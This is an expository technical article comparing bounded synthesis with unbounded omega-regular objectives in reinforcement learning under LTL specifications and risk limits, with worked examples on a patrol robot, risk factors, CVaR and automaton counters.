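# Reinforcement learning with logic specifications and risk limits: bounded synthesis compared with unbounded objectives

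## The problem and the concepts it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Usually the designer writes a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe writing a good reward by hand as tedious and error-prone. A growing body of work therefore lets the designer write a requirement, such as "visit the checkpoint again and again and never enter the red area", as a logical formula and derives the reward from it automatically.

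A path of the agent either satisfies such a specification or does not, but designers often also care about properties that vary by degree. Oura and Ushio (2022), in *Learning-based Bounded Synthesis for Semi-MDPs with LTL Specifications*, give the example of a robot that patrols a museum. The duration of a round trip depends on the random time the robot spends in each exhibition room. Two patrols may both satisfy the specification even though one repeatedly takes the robot through rooms where it risks a long delay.

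The agent must satisfy a specification with the highest possible probability while keeping expected risk low, in a random system whose probabilities it does not know. Oura and Ushio use bounded synthesis, which limits to K the number of times an automaton built from the specification may pass through bad states. *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2023) trains agents to satisfy specifications without such a limit. Comparing the two approaches requires some vocabulary from probability, logic and automata theory.

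### Decision processes, policies and learning

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with finite sets of states and actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, the process moves to state s′ with a fixed probability T(s′ | s, a), which depends only on s and a. The resulting infinite sequence of states and actions is called a path. Each state has labels, which are the facts that a specification can mention, such as "this is the checkpoint".

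An MDP measures time only in steps. In a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), each transition also takes a random amount of time, the dwell time, whose distribution may depend on the state before the transition, the action and the state after it. Oura and Ushio work with SMDPs. Falah and colleagues work with a special case, the continuous-time MDP, where the dwell time is exponentially distributed, so the probability that the process leaves state s within t time units is 1 − e^(−λt). The rate λ depends on the state and the action, and the average dwell time is 1/λ. Dwell times affect the risk, but they don't affect whether a robot keeps coming back to a checkpoint, which depends only on the order of the states.

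A policy is a rule for choosing the next action (Falah and colleagues call it a "schedule", Kazemi and colleagues a "strategy"). In general, the choice may depend on the whole history and may be random. A positional policy always takes the same action in a given state, regardless of what happened before.

Positional policies are easy to learn and store, but they cannot satisfy some specifications. Falah and colleagues give an example with a neutral state between a blue state and a green one, where the agent must visit both colours infinitely often. Under a positional policy, the agent always moves in the same direction from the neutral state, so it cannot do this. It needs a little memory to track which colour to visit next.

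Once a policy fixes the choices, the path depends only on chance, so every set of paths has a probability. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a path it produces satisfies the specification.

An agent that acts forever collects infinitely many rewards, and their plain sum may be infinite. Discounting avoids this. It multiplies the reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

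r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, and a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.00003 of its value. This is a problem for tasks without an end, because whether something happens "again and again" depends on what happens arbitrarily late in the path. Kazemi and colleagues make this objection at length. They point out that setting γ very close to one makes learning slow and possibly unstable, and that how close it must be depends on probabilities the agent does not know.

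Q-learning is the standard algorithm for learning under discounting. The agent keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, its current estimate of the discounted reward that follows if it takes a in s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each time it observes a transition from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

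The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far one observation moves the estimate. Suppose the old entry is 0, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new entry is 0.1 × (1 + 4.5) = 0.55. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α at a suitable pace, the table converges to the true values, and the best policy takes the action with the highest entry in each state. When the numbers are costs or risks rather than rewards, a minimum replaces the maximum. Falah and colleagues use a continuous-time version in which γ is smaller when the dwell time just observed is longer.

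Q-learning is a "model-free" method, meaning that it never estimates the transition probabilities. A model-based method estimates these probabilities first and then uses them to compute a policy.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for infinite sequences. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a paper on training agents for many logical tasks at once, credits it to Pnueli's work of 1977. An LTL formula combines labels with the usual "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬) and with a few operators about time. G means always and F means eventually. If r marks the checkpoint, then

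- F r means that the robot reaches the checkpoint at least once;
- G r means that it is at the checkpoint at every step;
- GF r means that at every step a visit is happening or still to come, so that the robot visits the checkpoint infinitely often.

The negation of GF r is FG ¬r: from some step on, the robot never visits the checkpoint again.

Falah and colleagues use a slightly richer formula, G ¬p ∧ GF g, for a rover on Mars. The rover must never enter the purple zone, a crevasse, and must visit the green zones, where it explores, again and again. The order of the symbols matters. Oura and Ushio want a robot to avoid a red area labeled c, which is G ¬c, but the formula in their letter has ¬G c. Taken literally, that requires only that the robot be outside the red area at least once. Their verbal description makes it clear that they mean G ¬c, but the slip shows that a formal specification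 can also contain mistakes.

GF r contains no deadline, which is the source of much of the disagreement about K. A robot that reaches the checkpoint at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies the formula as fully as one that reaches it every second step.

An omega-regular objective is any property of infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. Every LTL formula describes one, but LTL cannot express some of them, such as "r holds at every second step, whatever happens in between".

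### Automata and the product

This kind of automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads the labels of a path one at a time and updates its state after each. The sequence of states it goes through is called a run. Because the path never ends, a run has no last state, so the acceptance condition must apply to the whole run.

A Büchi automaton has a set of accepting states, and it accepts a sequence if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough for GF r. The automaton moves to the accepting state whenever it reads r and to the other state otherwise.

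Co-Büchi acceptance turns this round. A co-Büchi automaton has rejecting states, and a run may visit them only finitely often. In Oura and Ushio's definition the automaton may have many runs on the same sequence, and it accepts only if every one of them meets the condition. For GF r one can picture it like this. At any step a new run may branch off into a rejecting state, where it stays until the next r. If r keeps returning, every run gets out again. If r stops returning, a run that branched off after the last r stays in the rejecting state forever, and the automaton rejects the sequence. Bounded synthesis replaces "finitely often" in this condition by "at most K times". (Oura and Ushio call the rejecting states "accepting", following a common convention for the notation. The word is confusing next to a Büchi automaton, where accepting states are the good ones.)

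To learn with an automaton, the agent runs it alongside the decision process. The product of the two is a larger decision process whose states are pairs (s, q), where s is the state of the original process and q is the state of the automaton. The agent's action changes s probabilistically, as before, and the label changes q. The agent does not need to build the product in advance, because it can update q as it goes.

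The automaton state q gives the policy memory. In the blue and green example above, q can record which colour the agent has to visit next, so a positional policy on the product can alternate between them. But the product can be larger than the original process. It can have as many pairs as the number of process states times the number of automaton states, although many pairs never occur. In the largest benchmark of Falah and colleagues, a queueing system, the number of states grows from 11,045 to 24,672.

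A Büchi automaton may be nondeterministic, meaning that it sometimes has several possible next states, and the right choice may depend on labels that have yet to come. In the product, the agent has to choose before seeing those labels, so the best satisfaction probability in the product may be lower than the true one. Automata for which the two are always equal are called "good for MDPs". Every omega-regular objective has such an automaton, and Falah and colleagues assume that the specification is given as one.

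In the product, any omega-regular objective reduces to visiting a certain set of states infinitely often. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, call this recurrence and treat it as the core of LTL and omega-regular objectives. So an example whose only objective is GF r is more representative than it looks.

### Safety and liveness

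A finite observation can prove a violation of some specifications but not of others. If the rover must never enter the crevasse, it violates the specification the moment it enters, and nothing it does afterwards can repair the violation. If the rover must visit the green zones infinitely often, no finite observation can prove a failure, because the rover might still visit them later.

Lamport informally distinguished safety properties from liveness properties, and Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise, as *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) recounts. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. G ¬p is a safety property. F r and GF r are liveness properties, so no finite observation can refute them.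 A single visit to r confirms F r, but no finite observation can confirm GF r. The rover's full specification, G ¬p ∧ GF g, is neither a safety property nor a liveness property because it combines one of each.

Adding a deadline changes the classification. "Visit the checkpoint at least once in every 20 steps" is a safety property, because 20 consecutive steps without a visit violate it whatever happens later. Any sequence that satisfies it also satisfies GF r, but the converse is false. The robot that visits at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies GF r but misses the deadline.

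Safety properties are easier to work with than liveness properties in several ways. *Reactive Safety* (2011) notes that one can prove them by induction over single steps and check them with a monitor while the system runs. Liveness proofs also need a ranking function, which measures how far the system is from its goal and must keep decreasing. A learning agent only ever has finitely many observations. Some of these can show that a safety property has been violated, so penalizing them makes a natural reward, but no finite sequence of observations can show that GF r has been violated.

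### Surely and almost surely

If you toss a fair coin forever, it will land heads at least once with probability one. The probability of n tails in a row is 1/2^n, which is 1/1,024 for ten tails and goes to zero as n grows. An endless sequence of tails is still a possible outcome, even though its probability is zero.

An event happens surely if it happens on every possible path, and almost surely if it happens with probability one. If you toss a fair coin forever, it lands heads at least once almost surely but not surely, because an endless run of tails is possible but has probability zero. The two notions differ only on infinite paths. After a million tosses, the probability of no heads is tiny but positive, so heads is neither sure nor almost sure.

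The distinction also applies to policies. In the blue and green example, an agent without memory could toss a coin each time it stands in the middle. It would visit both colours infinitely often with probability one, but on some paths the coin would always send it to blue. The agent with memory alternates between the colours on every path. Both agents have a satisfaction probability of one, so we can't use that probability to distinguish them.

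### A patrol robot and a door

This example is small enough to work out by hand. A patrol robot is either in a corridor C or at a checkpoint R, and a door leads from the corridor to the checkpoint. The robot starts in C. In the corridor, it may wait or try to go through the door, which succeeds with probability p. If the attempt fails, the robot stays in the corridor. From the checkpoint, it always returns to the corridor.

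| State | Action | Next state | Risk of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | wait | C | 1 |
| C | go | R with probability p, otherwise C | 1 |
| R | return | C | 10 |

The label r marks R, and the specification is GF r: the robot must visit the checkpoint infinitely often.

The last column holds the risk factors. A risk factor is a number computed for a single transition from the distribution of its dwell time. Oura and Ushio allow different formulas, and in their experiment they use the mean plus the standard deviation. If the dwell times are exponentially distributed, the standard deviation equals the mean, so the numbers in the table would fit a robot that averages half a minute per step in the corridor and five minutes per step at the checkpoint. The long-term risk of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the risk factors along the path.

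The door comes in two versions. The reliable door has p = 1, so every attempt succeeds. The unreliable door has p = 1/2, so each attempt is equally likely to succeed or fail, independently of the others. The robot does not know p in advance.

This example is designed so that the specification conflicts with limiting risk. GF r requires the robot to visit the checkpoint infinitely often, and each step there has ten times the risk of a step in the corridor. But the specification sets no deadline, so the robot can wait between visits.

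### With a bound and without one

Oura and Ushio impose the bound K on the specification, which gives the bounded objective, and add the risk. Oura, Ushio and Sakakibara (2021), in *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*, had already used bounded synthesis to reduce learning under an LTL specification to a safety condition, with a negative reward for unsafe states, but without risk from dwell times. In their 2022 letter, Oura and Ushio move to SMDPs and look for a policy that satisfies the bounded objective with the highest possible probability and has a low long-term risk. They say they use bounded synthesis because of the size of Rabin automata, another type of automaton on infinite sequences, which several earlier methods needed.

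Falah, Guha and Trivedi contrast Oura and Ushio's work with their own in the introduction to their paper. They correctly describe Oura and Ushio's task as combining an omega-regular objective with an expected risk, and they criticize how it handles the omega-regular objective. Bounded synthesis, they write, needs a bound on the visits to co-Büchi states and so reduces the specification to a safety objective, which is straightforward to translate into rewards. Their own approach "does not require any bound from the practitioner" and can handle general omega-regular objectives. It gives the agent an occasional reward in accepting states instead of a penalty for too many visits to co-Büchi states.

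The criticism is largely fair, since the designer has to supply K, which appears nowhere in GF r. But the word "general" could mislead, because bounded synthesis does not limit the designer to a smaller class of specifications. Every omega-regular objective has a co-Büchi automaton of the branching kind above, although Oura and Ushio treat only LTL. K makes the objective stricter. A policy that satisfies the bounded objective also satisfies the original specification, but a policy may satisfy the original specification and exceed the bound.

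The criticism also does not affect the second half of the task, because Falah and colleagues treat no risk objective. Under their satisfaction semantics, the agent maximises the probability of visiting the good states infinitely often, while under their expectation semantics, which takes time into account, it maximises the long-run average share of time it spends in them. In the Mars example, the satisfaction semantics suits a single rover, which should avoid any route with a chance of ending in the crevasse. The expectation semantics suits a fleet of drones, where the operator can accept losing a few in return for more time over the green zones. This semantics treats dwell time in good states as something to maximise and has no separate quantity to keep low. Falah and colleagues limit their comparison with Oura and Ushio to the satisfaction semantics.

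The two papers solve different problems, so comparing their methods on a common benchmark would give results that are hard to interpret. For the patrol robot, Oura and Ushio's method needs a value of K and a formula for the risk factors, and it is meant to find a policy that does well on both the bounded objective and the risk. The method of Falah and colleagues needs neither input, and under its satisfaction semantics, a robot that goes to the checkpoint at every opportunity and one that waits a thousand steps before each visit are equally good, whatever the difference in risk.

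## Stating the risk and how it ranks against the specification

The risk factors in the patrol example were given as 1 for a step in the corridor and 10 for a step at the checkpoint. In practice, the designer has to compute risk factors from dwell times. Oura and Ushio suggest two rules for computing a transition's risk factor from the distribution D of its dwell time.

### Two risk factors

One rule takes a quantile of the dwell time τ:

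f_α(D) = inf { t : P(τ > t) < α }

This is the point beyond which a longer dwell time has a probability below α. With α = 0.05, the robot exceeds it in about one case out of twenty. The other rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation σ to the mean μ:

f_λ(D) = μ + λσ, with λ between 0 and 1

Setting λ = 0 ignores variability altogether.

The two rules can rank the same options differently. Suppose a visit to one museum room takes 1 minute in 96% of cases and 101 minutes in the other 4%, while a visit to a second room always takes 10 minutes. The first room has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 19.6, so with λ = 1 its risk factor is 24.6, compared with 10 for the second room. With α = 0.05, the first room's risk factor is only 1, because the long visit is too rare to affect the quantile, and the second room's is still 10. Designers concerned about rare long delays should therefore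 be careful with quantiles.

For exponential dwell times, the choice makes no difference because both rules give a fixed multiple of the mean. If the mean is m, the quantile is m·ln(1/α), which is about 3m for α = 0.05, and the other rule gives (1 + λ)m. In Oura and Ushio's experiment, every dwell time is exponential, so their risk factor is twice the mean. The policy with the lowest risk is then the one with the lowest average dwell times, so the experiment does not test whether the method avoids variability.

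The experiment also contains a slip. Oura and Ushio want dwell times to be longer near the walls of the grid, so they give the exponential distribution a parameter that grows towards two of the walls. But in the density they print, this parameter is the rate, so dwell times get shorter towards those two walls and the robot should prefer to be near them. In their results, the robot stays near the centre, which fits their verbal description.

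### Long-term risk

The long-term risk of a policy from state s is

V(s) = E[ Risk₀ + γ_r Risk₁ + γ_r² Risk₂ + … ]

where Riskₙ is the risk factor of the transition after n earlier ones and γ_r is a discount factor below 1. In the experiment γ_r is 0.9. With that value and the reliable door, a patrol robot that goes to the checkpoint at every opportunity collects the risks 1, 10, 1, 10 and so on, which gives (1 + 9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 52.6. A robot that waits in the corridor forever has a long-term risk of 10, but it violates GF r.

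The exponent n counts transitions, not minutes, so the long-term risk depends on how finely the designer divides up the process. If she models a ten-minute corridor as a single transition, everything after it has a weight of 0.9. If she models it as ten one-minute transitions, that weight falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

Discounting by elapsed time would avoid this. Falah and colleagues multiply a reward at time t by e^(−βt) for some β > 0 (they write α for β), and *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) discounts costs the same way. But elapsed time is a poor basis for discounting when the cost is time itself. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 per minute. On an infinite path, the discounted total is the integral of e^(−βt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/β for every policy, so a fast robot and a slow one would get the same score.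 Discounting per transition distinguishes them, so it is a sensible choice here even though it depends on the model.

Oura and Ushio define V only inside the winning region, the set of product states from which some policy satisfies the bounded objective with probability one, so risk on the way there does not count. If two routes reach the region with the same probability and one passes through a room with very long delays, both are optimal by their definition. The definition also does not distinguish between entering the region where the remaining risk is low and entering where it is high. This hardly matters for a long patrol with a short approach, but it could matter a lot when the approach is the dangerous part.

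### What a sum of risk factors misses

In this example, two routes lead to the same place. Route A has 25 transitions with independent, exponentially distributed dwell times, each with a mean of 1 minute. Route B is a single transition that always takes 40 minutes. We set λ = 1 and do not apply discounting.

Each transition on route A has a risk factor of 1 + 1 = 2, so the sum is 50. Route B has no variability and a risk factor of 40, so it is safer by this measure.

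The same formula can be applied to the total travel time. On route A the mean is 25. The variances of independent delays add up, but their standard deviations do not, so the variance is also 25 and the standard deviation is 5. The mean plus the standard deviation is 30, and route A is better. It takes longer than 40 minutes in fewer than one trip in 200. Summing the risk factors treats the long delays as if they all occurred on the same trip, although long and short delays largely cancel out on a typical trip. Quantiles have the same problem. With α = 0.05, the 25 risk factors on route A add up to about 75, while the total time exceeds 34 minutes in fewer than 5% of trips.

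With γ_r = 0.9, the sum for route A falls to about 18.6, so route A now ranks first. This is because the discount reduces the contribution of later transitions, not because the delays cancel out.

The sum can also make a policy look too safe. Oura and Ushio compute each risk factor from the dwell time for a given next state, so uncertainty about which state comes next adds nothing to it. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a transition that always takes 10 minutes or to one that always takes 90. Neither dwell time varies, so the expected risk factor is 50, and the action looks safer than one that always takes 60 minutes. But the action's duration has a mean of 50 minutes and a standard deviation of 40, which add up to 90.

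### Why use a sum anyway

An expected sum permits dynamic programming, which breaks a long decision problem into single steps. The lowest long-term risk V* satisfies

V*(s) = min over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ Risk(s, a, s′) + γ_r V*(s′) ]

The agent can find the best action in s from the values of the next states without tracking how much risk it has already accumulated, so a positional policy on the product is enough.

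Few other measures of risk have this property. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved that, with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only two kinds of continuous statistic of the total reward X, up to rescaling: the mean and the exponential utility (1/θ) log E[exp(θX)]. Most others fail because adding the same amount to every outcome can change which of two policies scores higher, so the best action would depend on the reward the agent had already collected.

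The exponential utility handles the two routes well. If X is the travel time and θ is 0.1, it gives about 26.3 for route A and 40 for route B, and it accounts for independent delays cancelling out. So dynamic programming alone doesn't force the designer to add up risk factors. But a patrol has no last step, and Oura and Ushio use discounting. The exponential utility loses the property under discounting, as Marthe and colleagues note. A workaround changes the utility at each step, so the policy must depend on the step number as well as the state.

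### Variance and conditional value-at-risk

A designer who cares about the spread of the total has two well-studied alternatives, and both are harder to optimise than an expected sum.

Variance is the older risk measure. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate its problems with a small example. An agent can stop with a reward of 0, or take a gamble that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose a second payment of 0 or 1. The goal is the highest expected reward with zero variance. An agent that ignores the result of the gamble has to stop at once and gets 0, but one that remembers it can take the second payment only after losing, for a total of exactly 1 every time. The best policy therefore depends on past rewards and gives up available reward after a win. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that even deciding whether a policy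 with zero variance exists is NP-hard, so an algorithm that is fast on every instance is unlikely to exist. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described an efficient approach for accumulated rewards as missing.

Whether the variance ranks below the mean or is traded off against it greatly affects how hard it is to find an optimal policy. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, study an agent that accumulates a weight until it reaches a target. A polynomial-time algorithm finds a positional solution if the agent first maximises the expected weight and then minimises the variance among the policies that achieve that maximum. If the agent instead maximises the mean minus a multiple of the variance, deciding whether this quantity can exceed a given value is EXPTIME-hard,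 which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, and an optimal policy may have to remember the accumulated weight up to some limit.

The other alternative, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For route A with α = 0.05 it is about 36 minutes, so even the slowest 5% of trips are faster on average than route B. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) combines limits on CVaR with limits on expectations and quantiles, and analyses how much memory and randomness the policies need.

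CVaR depends on whole paths, so the best policy may again depend on the past. The usual remedy is to add the total collected so far to the state, as *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control with Static Risk Measures* (2026) does the same for a wider class of risk measures over a fixed number of steps. This lets dynamic programming work again, but it makes the state space much larger. In Oura and Ushio's example, the grid has 25 cells and the automaton has 443 states, giving up to 11,075 pairs. Adding a running total rounded to 100 levels would raise that maximum to about 1.1 million.

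A remedy that needs less computation adds the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, to the state instead of the running total. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed that for CVaR this method, which had looked promising for several years, can return a suboptimal policy no matter how finely the risk levels are divided. A similar decomposition does work for quantiles. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) constructed an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for all starting risk levels. They advise training a separate policy for each level of interest.

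In the standard form of the running-total approach, the agent receives a reward only at the end, which makes learning slow. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread the reward over the steps and give a Q-learning algorithm with a convergence guarantee. So learning with CVaR is possible, but it requires a larger state space and introduces an approximation error.

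### Three ways to rank risk against the specification

The designer also has to decide how much satisfaction probability she would give up for a lower risk. Write P for a policy's satisfaction probability and V for its long-term risk. There are three common answers:

- Ranking: maximise P, then minimise V among the policies that achieve the maximum.
- Ceiling: maximise P subject to V ≤ c, for a chosen number c.
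- Weighted sum: maximise P − wV, for a chosen weight w.

Oura and Ushio use the ranking. Their optimal policy must maximise the probability of satisfying the bounded objective and, from every state of the winning region, have the lowest long-term risk among the policies that do so. They set no upper limit on long-term risk, so if every policy that satisfies the bounded objective is very risky, the least risky of them is still optimal.

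A single choice is enough to separate the three rules. Suppose action A satisfies the specification with probability 1 at a long-term risk of 10, and action B satisfies it with probability 0.8 at a risk of 4. (To compare them, count the risk from the start, not only inside the winning region.)

| Rule | Choice | Satisfaction probability | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A | 1 | 10 |
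| Ceiling c = 7 | A or B, each with probability 1/2 | 0.9 | 7 |
| Weighted sum, w below 0.033 | A | 1 | 10 |
| Weighted sum, w above 0.033 | B | 0.8 | 4 |

A ranks above B because it has the higher satisfaction probability, regardless of their risks. A would still rank higher if it had a risk of 10,000 and B satisfied the specification with probability 0.999.

Under the ceiling, the agent can't always choose A. If it always chooses B, it leaves 3 units of permitted risk unused. If it chooses A with probability x, the expected risk is 4 + 6x and the satisfaction probability is 0.8 + 0.2x. The ceiling allows x up to 1/2, which gives a satisfaction probability of 0.9. This policy respects the ceiling only on average, because half of the time the agent takes the action with a risk of 10.

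With the weighted sum, A scores 1 − 10w and B scores 0.8 − 4w. The scores are equal when w = 1/30, or about 0.033. At this weight the designer would give up 3.3 percentage points of satisfaction probability to save one unit of risk. Few designers could say in advance whether that is the right trade-off. The right weight also depends on the discount. If γ_r rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the discounted total of a constant risk per step grows tenfold, and w has to shrink accordingly. A ceiling on risk also has to change with γ_r. The ranking needs neither a weight nor a ceiling, and multiplying every risk factor by the same constant doesn't affect it.

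The weakness of the ranking is that risk only breaks ties. Exact ties may be rare outside the winning region, and an agent estimating probabilities from data could hardly recognise one. Inside the region, many policies may satisfy the specification with probability one, so there is often a real choice between them. This makes Oura and Ushio's decision to count risk only inside the region more reasonable.

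### Why a ceiling may require a coin toss

Always choosing A and always choosing B give two points in a diagram of risk against satisfaction probability, and random mixtures of the two give the straight line between them. A risk ceiling can fall anywhere along this line, so the best permitted point may lie between the ends, which requires a random policy. A weighted sum always has a maximum at one end of the line, and at w = 1/30 all the mixtures tie, so no weight makes the even mixture the only best choice.

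Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove the corresponding fact for variance with an equally small example. One action's reward has mean 0 and variance 0, and the other's has mean 1 and variance 1. If the variance may not exceed 1/2, the only permitted deterministic policy earns nothing, but the agent can choose the second action with probability 1/4 and earn 1/4 on average. Memory can sometimes replace this randomization, as in another of their examples, where the agent bases its choice on an earlier, otherwise irrelevant random event.

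Some designers will not accept a robot that chooses at random when safety is at stake. Suppose they have a third action, C, with a satisfaction probability of 0.88 at a risk of 7. Under the ceiling of 7, C is the best deterministic choice. But it is not optimal for any weight, because it lies below the line between A and B. At w = 1/30, it scores 0.647, while A and B each score 0.667. Piribauer and colleagues give a similar example, in which one of four actions is not optimal for any weight on the variance. Trying many weights can therefore miss the best deterministic policy under a ceiling.

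*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015), an early formulation with expected costs, limits the probability of failure instead of the cost. It requires the probability of reaching a bad state to be at most λ (here a probability, not the weight on the standard deviation) and minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal. In the example with A and B, requiring a satisfaction probability of at least 0.9 and minimising risk leads to the same even mixture. Junges and colleagues assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the costs, so they can compute a set of safe choices before the agent moves and restrict Q-learning to that set. If the result may not be optimal, they compute another set and repeat. In one benchmark, a robot crosses a grid while a janitor moves at random, and the first round found the lowest safe cost, 88.6.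 They note that a randomised policy may have a lower cost than every deterministic one, but their implementation searches only for deterministic choices because there are infinitely many ways to randomise.

Their method also has to handle conflicts between choices in different states, which don't arise in the winning region. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a and b in one state and between c and d in another, and the probability of reaching the bad state must not exceed 0.3. Every combination is safe except a with c, which reaches the bad state with probability 0.36. Each action is part of some safe policy, so the agent can't decide whether a is allowed without knowing what it will do in the other state. Junges and colleagues show that the number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the winning region, the bounded objective is a safety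 condition that must hold with probability one, so an action is allowed exactly when all its possible next states are in the region too. The agent can check this one state at a time and then minimise the long-term risk over the actions that remain.

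## Turning the specification into a safety condition

Bounded synthesis turns GF r, which is not itself a safety condition, into one by counting visits to rejecting states. The technique comes from reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from logical specifications.

### Where bounded synthesis comes from

In reactive synthesis, the environment may send any input at any time, and the inputs have no probabilities. The controller therefore has to satisfy the specification surely, meaning on every resulting sequence.

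The classical method translates the LTL formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, makes this automaton deterministic and then solves a game between the controller and the environment. Making the automaton deterministic is the hard step. For finite sequences, it is enough to use a subset construction, which tracks the set of states that the original automaton could be in. For infinite sequences, this set doesn't show whether any single run keeps visiting accepting states. Safra's procedure preserves that information and produces a deterministic Rabin automaton. This automaton has a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often.

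Safra's procedure proved very difficult to implement. Filiot, Jin and Raskin, in *Antichains and Compositional Algorithms for LTL Synthesis* (2011), explain that each state of the new automaton is a coloured tree of subsets of the old states, and that nobody knows a good symbolic data structure for such trees. The resulting game is a Rabin game, and deciding who wins it is NP-complete.

Kupferman and Vardi avoided the procedure in 2005 by using branching co-Büchi automata, which the literature calls universal. Schewe and Finkbeiner built on this idea in *Bounded Synthesis* (2007), but their bound was originally on the number of states of the controller. They wanted to synthesise distributed systems, such as two processes that share a resource and each see only their own requests. Whether correct processes exist is undecidable even for this small architecture. Limiting the number of states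 makes the question finite, so a solver for Boolean formulas can answer it. Schewe and Finkbeiner also doubted that anyone would want the huge controllers the theory allows, since these would probably not fit into the available memory.

Limiting the controller's size also limits how often a run can visit rejecting states, as explained below. Filiot and colleagues made the limit on visits the main parameter. Oura and colleagues, and later Oura and Ushio, brought this limit, called K, into reinforcement learning.

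### From the formula to the counters

The construction first negates the formula and builds a nondeterministic Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the sequences violating the original formula. It then keeps all states and transitions, relabels the accepting states as rejecting, and requires every run to satisfy the co-Büchi condition. This gives a universal co-Büchi automaton for the original formula. The number of states may be exponential in the length of the formula, but the construction so far requires no determinisation.

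For GF r, this gives the branching automaton described earlier. One run stays in the initial state q₀. Each step without r sends another run into the rejecting state q₁, where it stays until the next r moves it to a harmless third state.

To check that no run makes more than K rejecting visits, a deterministic automaton has to follow many runs at once. For each state q, it keeps a counter F(q) that holds the largest number of rejecting visits made by any run now in q. The counter is −1 if no run is in q, and it stops at K + 1, which means that a run has exceeded the bound. The largest number is enough because two runs in the same state have the same possible continuations, so the one with more visits so far will exceed the bound first.

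When the automaton reads a label, it updates every counter:

F′(q′) = max { min(K + 1, F(q) + [q′ is rejecting]) }

The maximum runs over all states q with F(q) ≠ −1 from which the label allows a move to q′. If no such q exists, F′(q′) is −1. The square bracket is 1 if q′ is rejecting and 0 otherwise. At the start, the counter is 0 for the initial state (or 1 if it is rejecting) and −1 for all other states.

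The following table traces GF r with K = 2:

| Label | Counter of q₀ | Counter of q₁ | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | safe |
| none | 0 | 2 | safe |
| r | 0 | −1 (cleared) | safe |
| none | 0 | 1 | safe |
| none | 0 | 2 | safe |
| none | 0 | 3 | unsafe |

At the second step, one run enters q₁ from q₀ with a count of 0 + 1 = 1, and another stays in q₁ with a count of 1 + 1 = 2. The counter keeps the larger count, 2. At the third step, r removes every run from q₁. The table leaves out the third state, which needs no counter because runs there never visit a rejecting state again.

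The maximum matters more when several obligations overlap. Filiot and colleagues use the specification that every request must eventually receive a grant. With K = 1, their controller may withhold the grant once after a request, but must give it at its next turn. If a new request arrives in the meantime, the runs for the two requests meet in the same state and the counter keeps the older run's value, so the new request doesn't extend the deadline.

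### One unsafe state, and the product

Once a counter reaches K + 1, some run has exceeded the bound, and no later label can change that. All states of the deterministic automaton with such a counter can therefore merge into a single unsafe state that the automaton can never leave. In the example, this state also keeps a record of the violation, which would otherwise be lost when the next r clears the counter. The bounded objective is now to never enter the unsafe state.

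The agent runs the counters alongside the decision process, as with any automaton. With K = 2 and the reliable door, the patrol robot's product has only four states:

| Product state | wait | go | return |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, counter 1 | C, counter 2 | R, cleared | |
| C, counter 2 | unsafe | R, cleared | |
| R, cleared | | | C, counter 1 |
| unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The robot may wait once in each round, but not twice.

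In this table, the automaton reads the label of the state that the robot enters. In Oura and colleagues' printed definition, it reads the label of the state that the robot leaves. They also let the automaton read the initial state's label before the first move, so under that definition it would read that label twice. The values in their worked example are correct only if the automaton reads the new state's label, so the printed definition looks like another slip.

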